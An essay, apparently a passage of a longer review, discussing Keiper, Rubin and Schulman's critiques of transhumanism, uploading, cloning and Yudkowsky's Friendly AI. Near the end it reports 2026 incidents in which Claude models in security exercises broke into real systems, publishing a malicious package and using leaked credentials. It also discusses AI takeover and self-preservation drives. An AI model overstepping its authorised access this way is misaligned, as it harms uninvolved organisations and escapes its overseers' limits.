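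Toleration works best when one person's choice doesn't put pressure on another's. An implant that made office workers faster would put a lot of pressure on colleagues without one. Bailey partly saw this, accepting that some enhancements become more valuable as more people have them and worrying that governments would then be tempted to require them. Still, toleration doesn't fully answer Keiper, who proposed no ban. He was asking what people should want, and a right to choose doesn't settle that.

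### Whether a brain is a computer

Keiper expected people to conclude from successful implants that the brain is only a computer and the self is only software. His answer fills one paragraph, but it has several steps:

1. Engineers can connect a brain to a machine so that the two do a particular job together.
2. Two things can work together without being the same kind of thing.
3. So a working implant does not show that the brain is a computer.
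4. Human beings are "psychophysical unities". Mind and body form one being, which is neither a machine nor a ghost inside one.
5. So a machine is unlikely to duplicate a human being.

Keiper doesn't state the second step, but his argument needs it, and it is plainly true. A saddle fits a horse, but that doesn't show that horses are made of leather. A materialist, who thinks the mind is entirely physical, can accept the first three steps and the half of step four that says there is no ghost. He rejects the other half, that a unity of mind and body is not a machine, which step five depends on. He thinks that because the brain obeys the laws of physics, engineers could in principle copy whatever it does, and copy the body too if thinking needs one.

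Keiper offers no argument for step four, and his own history of the field makes it look less secure. José Delgado, a Yale neuroscientist, stimulated a patient's brain so that the man slowly turned his head from side to side. When Delgado asked what he was doing, the man said he was looking for his slippers, or that he had heard a noise. Delgado concluded that free will was an illusion. Keiper acknowledged that readers might wonder about this but did not pursue the question. The experiment counts against the idea of a ghost in the machine, but it is equally consistent with a person being a psychophysical unity or a machine.

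Keiper was also inconsistent about the far future. He dismissed predictions about the transhumanist world as pointless, then predicted in the next paragraph that no machine was likely to match or surpass the human mixture of "excellence, depravity, dignity, and uncertainty".

Uploading also depends on a premise about what makes someone the same person over time. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a person was a pattern of activity in the head and body: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." The political scientist Charles Rubin attacked this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), published in the journal's first issue. He argued that our bodies shape what we long for and how we understand the world, and that a machine copy would think far faster, forget nothing and have different interests. The nearest comparison he could find was between an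 adult and the baby that adult used to be, and he concluded that uploading might be the death of the self.

I doubt the comparison helps him, since nearly everyone believes they survived being a baby.

A harder case for Moravec is a scan that leaves the original brain alive. Two people would then have the same pattern, and they can't both be the person who was scanned.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more relaxed, Zimmer (2011) reports in *Brain Cuttings*. Chalmers suggested that waking each morning is a bit like the start of a new person. If that is good enough for ordinary survival, he said, it is good enough for an upload that someone reconstructs after your death. But a sleeper wakes in the same body, so the analogy persuades only those who already agree with Moravec that the body doesn't matter.

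### Rubin's "extinctionists" and the Futurisms blog

Rubin called the whole programme the "extinctionist project", meaning the hope that intelligent machines will replace human beings and the belief that they should. His best argument against it, which doesn't depend on personal identity, concerns what the machines would want. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the machine future attractive by promising things that humans want, such as immortality and perfect health. Humans want those things because their bodies get ill and die. Machines without such bodies might want something else entirely, so nobody today can say that their world would be better or that they would treat us kindly.

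Moravec conceded part of this. He expected uploaded people to change gradually until their old memories sat unused in an archive. Rubin added that the theory of evolution does not imply that a species has a duty to help with its own extinction.

The label fits Moravec, who wrote cheerfully of a world in which machines had swept away the human race. It is unfair to Naam, who wanted married couples to understand each other, and to Bailey, who wanted people to live longer. Rubin later developed the argument in his book *Eclipse of Man*. *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticized his case as haphazardly built.

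In autumn 2009 The New Atlantis started Futurisms, a blog about transhumanism and related movements. Rubin and Ari Schulman were the main authors, and Keiper contributed. The opening post admitted that the movements were small and that many people thought them silly or even crazy. It gave three reasons for covering them: their hopes were connected to the aims of modern science since Bacon and Descartes, human life could be disrupted if even a few of those hopes came true, and even pursuing them did harm. *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009), a sympathetic piece in First Things, found the claim about the aims of science a bit too general.

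The point about a few hopes coming true is stronger, but it closely resembles Patrick Lin's case for nanoethics, which Keiper had resisted two years earlier.

Keiper used the blog in January 2010 to repeat his call for a proper test of Drexler's ideas. That April he criticized Bryan Caplan, an economist who wanted to clone himself and raise the baby as his son. Caplan was sure the boy would be delighted, because "I would love to be raised by me". In *The Life of the Clone (and the Narcissism of the Cloner)*, Keiper replied that a clone born decades later might not share that view of Caplan as a father.

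Caplan had said that arguments against cloning insulted his identical twin sons. Keiper answered with a passage from the President's Council on Bioethics, which argued that twins start life together, neither knowing how the other will turn out, while a clone grows up in front of someone who has already lived with the same genes. The clone can see in advance his own baldness, his illnesses and perhaps how he will die.

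Kyle Munkittrick, a transhumanist blogger, replied in IEET's *A Clone of My Own continued* that cloning would raise no ethical problem once it was safe, given how many kinds of family already exist. Bailey's essay has some evidence for that kind of optimism. Critics in the 1970s and 1980s feared that parents would love children conceived by in vitro fertilisation less, but a later study found those families as well adjusted as others. Those children are not copies of a parent, however, so the study does not test Keiper's worry about Caplan's son.

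## The case against "Friendly" artificial intelligence

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence built to want what is good for people, rather than merely forced to obey rules. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out the idea in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Keiper and Ari Schulman attacked it in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a response to Charles Rubin's *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011). Rubin had compared Yudkowsky unfavourably with Karel Čapek, whose 1921 play *R.U.R.* ends with robots exterminating nearly everyone.

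Keiper and Schulman began by admitting that the subject "could be a big waste of time", since old magazines are full of predictions that never came true. They gave two reasons for taking it up anyway. The first was a movement to hasten the arrival of intelligent machines. It was still on the fringe, but it had projects at Oxford, bestselling authors and a "university" backed by Google and NASA. The second was military robots. In 2011 people still flew Predator drones by remote control, and American doctrine required a person to approve any use of force. But Keiper and Schulman thought weapons might soon work so fast that commanders would see waiting for human approval as "a strategically intolerable delay".

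They were close. Two AI systems, Israel's Lavender and America's Maven, reportedly helped armies pick targets much faster in Gaza in 2023 and Iran in 2026. Brian Boyd recounts this in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute. A person still decided on each strike, but news reports suggest that Maven's operators have far too little time to check the system's information, which leaves them little to do except press the button.

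### From Asimov's laws to a friendly will

The best-known rules for robots come from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who first stated his Three Laws in 1940. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov never meant the laws to work perfectly, and he got many of his plots from their loopholes. Some robotics researchers nevertheless later quoted them with approval.

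Yudkowsky thought the laws were based on a mistaken picture of a robot whose own wishes have to be held back by rules. Such a robot will look for loopholes, so he wanted engineers to create "a Friendly will" instead. When you decide to cross the street, he wrote, you don't worry that you will take "crossing" to mean paving it over, because you understand your own wish and want what it was for.

In reply, Keiper and Schulman quoted Yudkowsky's definition of a friendly AI as one that does what you ask without causing "involuntary pain, death, alteration, or violation of personal environment", and pointed out that this almost repeats the first two of Asimov's laws of robotics. The main change is that the robot wants to follow them. So they asked what a robot with perfectly good intentions would do.

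### The babysitter and the ice cream

Keiper and Schulman imagined a busy couple who leave their young children with a friendly robot. One child asks for a bowl of ice cream. By Yudkowsky's definition the robot should say yes, because the child has asked and ice cream doesn't cause involuntary pain or death. But the robot knows about fat and sugar, so perhaps it should say no, though it also knows that too little fat is bad for children. The right answer might also depend on whether the child has eaten dinner or is terribly sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether it may take the bowl away and how much force it may use. They concluded that the robot would have to resolve open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law before it could be sure of doing right.

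Their general argument goes like this:

1. To guarantee that a robot will act well, its makers must know which system of ethics is best and broadly agree on it.
2. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years without agreeing, and there is little reason to think they will ever finish.
3. So nobody can guarantee that a robot will act well.

A teenage babysitter has not settled ethics either. She asks the parents beforehand what the children may eat, or she gives the child a small bowl of ice cream and tells the parents later. Parents hire her without any guarantee, and most evenings go fine. Ice cream is also a poor example of a dispute about values, because most of the questions it raises are factual, such as what sugar does to children. Whether to let the child climb a tree is a better example, because somebody has to decide how much risk of a broken arm a more adventurous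 childhood is worth.

The argument depends on the word "guarantee". When Schulman summed up the essay on The New Atlantis' Futurisms blog, he called guaranteed friendliness in a sentient, autonomous being "a technical impossibility". One reader answered that keeping a government friendly was also an unsolved problem. People still live under governments, with elections and courts to limit the damage.

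Rubin had already asked whether "no more unreliable a friend than a human being" was a high enough standard for machines with much more power than any human. Suppose a good babysitter makes one serious mistake in 10,000 days of work, or about 27 years of working every day. Ten million equally careful robots would make 1,000 serious mistakes a day, and many could be the same mistake because the robots ran the same software. If a single machine ran a country's defences, even one serious mistake could be catastrophic.

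So the argument is weak for babysitters but much stronger for the very powerful machines Yudkowsky was writing about. It also gives people more reason to worry about those machines, because if nobody can make them reliably good and people build them anyway, humanity is depending on luck. Keiper and Schulman never drew this conclusion. They used the argument to show that Friendly AI researchers were philosophically naive, and they didn't say whether anyone should stop building advanced AI.

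*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) had argued that a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce, and that researchers should work on making AI benevolent. If that work is bound to fail, a treaty looks better by comparison, even if it is hard to enforce. Keiper had said in 2003 that a ban on nanotechnology would fail, which may be why he didn't propose one for AI here.

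### What better prediction leaves undecided

Keiper and Schulman's second argument is that foreseeing the consequences of an action doesn't help enough, because someone still has to decide how good or bad each consequence is. They are responding to a possible reply from believers in Friendly AI, that a superintelligent robot will see the consequences of its actions far better than people do.

They imagined a man who is holding a gun to someone's head and squeezing the trigger. An armed robot has a split second to act and can stop the gunman only by shooting him. Whatever the robot does, it breaks Yudkowsky's rule, either by causing a death or by letting one happen. They then varied the case so that the gunman is a police officer, or his victim is a mad scientist who says he has found the cure for cancer and has told nobody.

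A utilitarian multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and picks the action with the best total. In the simplest version of the case, there is a 90% chance that the gunman will kill his victim, and the robot's shot would certainly kill the gunman. If the two lives count equally, holding fire loses an expected 0.9 of a life and shooting loses 1, so the robot should hold fire. If an innocent person's life counts double, the expected loss from holding fire rises to 1.8, so the robot should shoot. Better prediction might raise the 90% to 99%, but neither answer would change. The choice depends on the weight given to innocence, which more computing power cannot supply.

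This is the best argument in the essay. Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in 2001, when he imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a friendly traffic computer could settle the quarrel by finding out. Some real moral disputes are partly like this, and better prediction would narrow them. But Yudkowsky invented the planet because, as he admitted, he couldn't think of an interesting issue that people had argued entirely in such terms.

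### The definition Yudkowsky had already replaced

Keiper and Schulman took their definition of friendliness from the 2001 document, where Yudkowsky offered it as an intuitive description. He wrote that a similar short summary was addressed to "my fellow humans, not to a proto-AI". Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) replaced that part of the theory.

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. A helper who hands over box A has obeyed Fred without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI should act only where those improved wishes agree. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely and visibly.

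The plan was meant to spare programmers from writing a moral code by hand. Yudkowsky was as scornful of short codes as Keiper and Schulman. He pictured human values as a sum of 245 terms. A machine that had learned only the first ten would ignore the other 235, and might keep people from harm "at the cost of our liberty". Keiper and Schulman had the same worry in 2011, when they objected to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that humanity might need an "AI Nanny".

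Extrapolated volition would handle the ice cream case quite well, because the robot would consider what the parents would allow if they knew everything it knew about sugar, fat and their child's mood. But the first argument still partly applies, since somebody has to decide whose wishes count, what makes a person's wishes "improved", and how to combine them. Under one draft rule, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Weighing preferences this way is a moral choice, and Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rule before he finished the paper. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, the plan's two main problems are that it would be extremely hard to build and that human values might not converge at all.

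Yudkowsky announced in his 2004 paper that it was already obsolete, so a critic in 2011 could fairly have complained that he was hard to pin down. But the central idea lasted. In a 2010 paper, he and his colleagues still suggested that an AI might do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knew. They thought it might be possible to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, but not how things would turn out. Keiper and Schulman mostly demanded guaranteed outcomes. They also called Friendly AI theorists' ignorance of ethics "frankly astonishing", a year after the 2010 paper had cited the philosopher John Rawls. One citation doesn't show much knowledge of ethics, but the charge needed more support than they gave it.

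Keiper and Schulman were less fair on the subject of danger. They wrote that Yudkowsky found it "outright silly" to believe that a murderous AI would make speeches about humans being obsolete. Yudkowsky used those words for stories about robots that rebel out of burning resentment. He argued that resentment evolved in tribes of primates and that a machine would have no reason to feel it. Keiper and Schulman reported that reasoning correctly, but then wrote that the machines he envisioned would be "utterly unconcerned with either wiping out or reforming" human beings.

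That may describe the AI Yudkowsky hoped for, but he didn't expect it to come about by itself. He wrote in the same chapter that he was not arguing "we have nothing to worry about", only that Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things. By 2004 he was warning that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He expected most careless designers to get everyone killed. The 2011 essay gives little sign that he was one of the most frightened people in the field.

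### Needs and friends

The third argument comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "only living things have needs and act on needs." An animal has to keep renewing its own body or it dies. Hunger, fear and desire arise from that need, and things matter to the animal only because of them. A machine takes in data, but it has nothing at stake. Keiper and Schulman inferred that a machine without longings of its own could never understand human longings, and that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend."

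Yudkowsky could accept the last part, because he never promised a friend in that sense. In 2001 he said the term described behaviour that people would call friendly and didn't imply copying the human instinct for friendship. The "friends and drinking companions" could come later, once safer machines had made sure nothing terrible would happen.

It is also doubtful that a machine must have longings to understand them. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn a great deal about what migraine patients want. She might still not care about them, and a machine might likewise understand people perfectly well without caring about them. That possibility is worse than the one Keiper and Schulman described, and it was already the focus of the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues. They expected the danger to come from indifferent machines, which would take the energy and materials people need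 to live and use them for other purposes.

A machine also doesn't need a metabolism to act as if it had needs. The 2010 paper points out that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid destruction, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Sharing human longings doesn't guarantee kindness either, since humans share them and still fight wars with each other.

### The break-ins of 2026

Companies went ahead without agreement among philosophers. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly on a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find text hidden on a target machine. They had been told in their instructions that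 they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

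Keiper and Schulman were right that nobody could guarantee good behaviour, and Anthropic conceded, as TechSpot reported, that its models are not "perfectly aligned". But their reason doesn't explain these failures, because a Kantian and a utilitarian would both tell a model not to break into a stranger's database to win an exercise. Anthropic blamed reasoning biased towards finishing the task and a willingness to do harm along the way, problems that engineers would still face even if philosophers settled ethics.

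Another case looks more like one of Asimov's plots. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as allowed because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

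Yudkowsky's prediction about motives fits the evidence fairly well. Anthropic found no resentment, no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide what had happened. The conditions were extreme, since the company had told the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards included in its public versions. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Training seems to have improved the models' conduct without any agreed theory of ethics, but it is still far from guaranteeing that they will behave safely.

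### Schulman's second look

The 2011 essay is still the standard citation for the case against "Friendly" AI. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* article cites Keiper and Schulman as the critics who say that nobody can ever guarantee friendly behaviour.

Schulman, by then the journal's editor, returned to AI in *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023). He had studied computer science and worked on Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense for a computer by hand, and he thought that scepticism about AI had usually been right. ChatGPT changed his mind about much of that. He gave it the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet" and found that it could typically tell what "it" meant. People work that out from an unspoken sense of how raincoats and bathtubs behave, and earlier systems had failed at such tasks for decades.

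Schulman still held that these systems were not conscious, but he now credited them with what looked like a flexible, general grasp of the world. That makes the third argument of 2011 harder to defend, at least its claim that a machine without longings can't comprehend ours.

Schulman thought it right to worry about extinction, but found it "difficult to imagine a plausible path" from the AI of 2023 to a machine takeover, and expected social disruption, such as upheavals in jobs, to come sooner. According to the journal's *Mind & Human Nature* page, his essay was part of a symposium that also included a piece by Adam Elkus, who argued that predictions of an AI apocalypse overrate raw intelligence. Since then, Mythos 5 has shown that a model can break into real systems without anyone intending it to. That is one piece of the path Schulman found hard to imagine, though Anthropic's four cases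 each involved a single model working on a single task.

Schulman's concern with disruption goes back to the end of the 2011 essay, where he and Keiper asked what would happen to people if friendly machines worked perfectly. They described two common answers, that everybody would take up gardening, poetry and philosophy, or that people would turn into the idle blobs of the film *WALL-E*. They believed neither, because they thought human beings were stuck somewhere between beasts and gods.

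A small piece of evidence supports Boyd. The philosopher Jennifer Frey found that students in her honours college at the University of Tulsa almost never used AI to cheat. She thought this was because they had realised that their humanity was at stake in their education.
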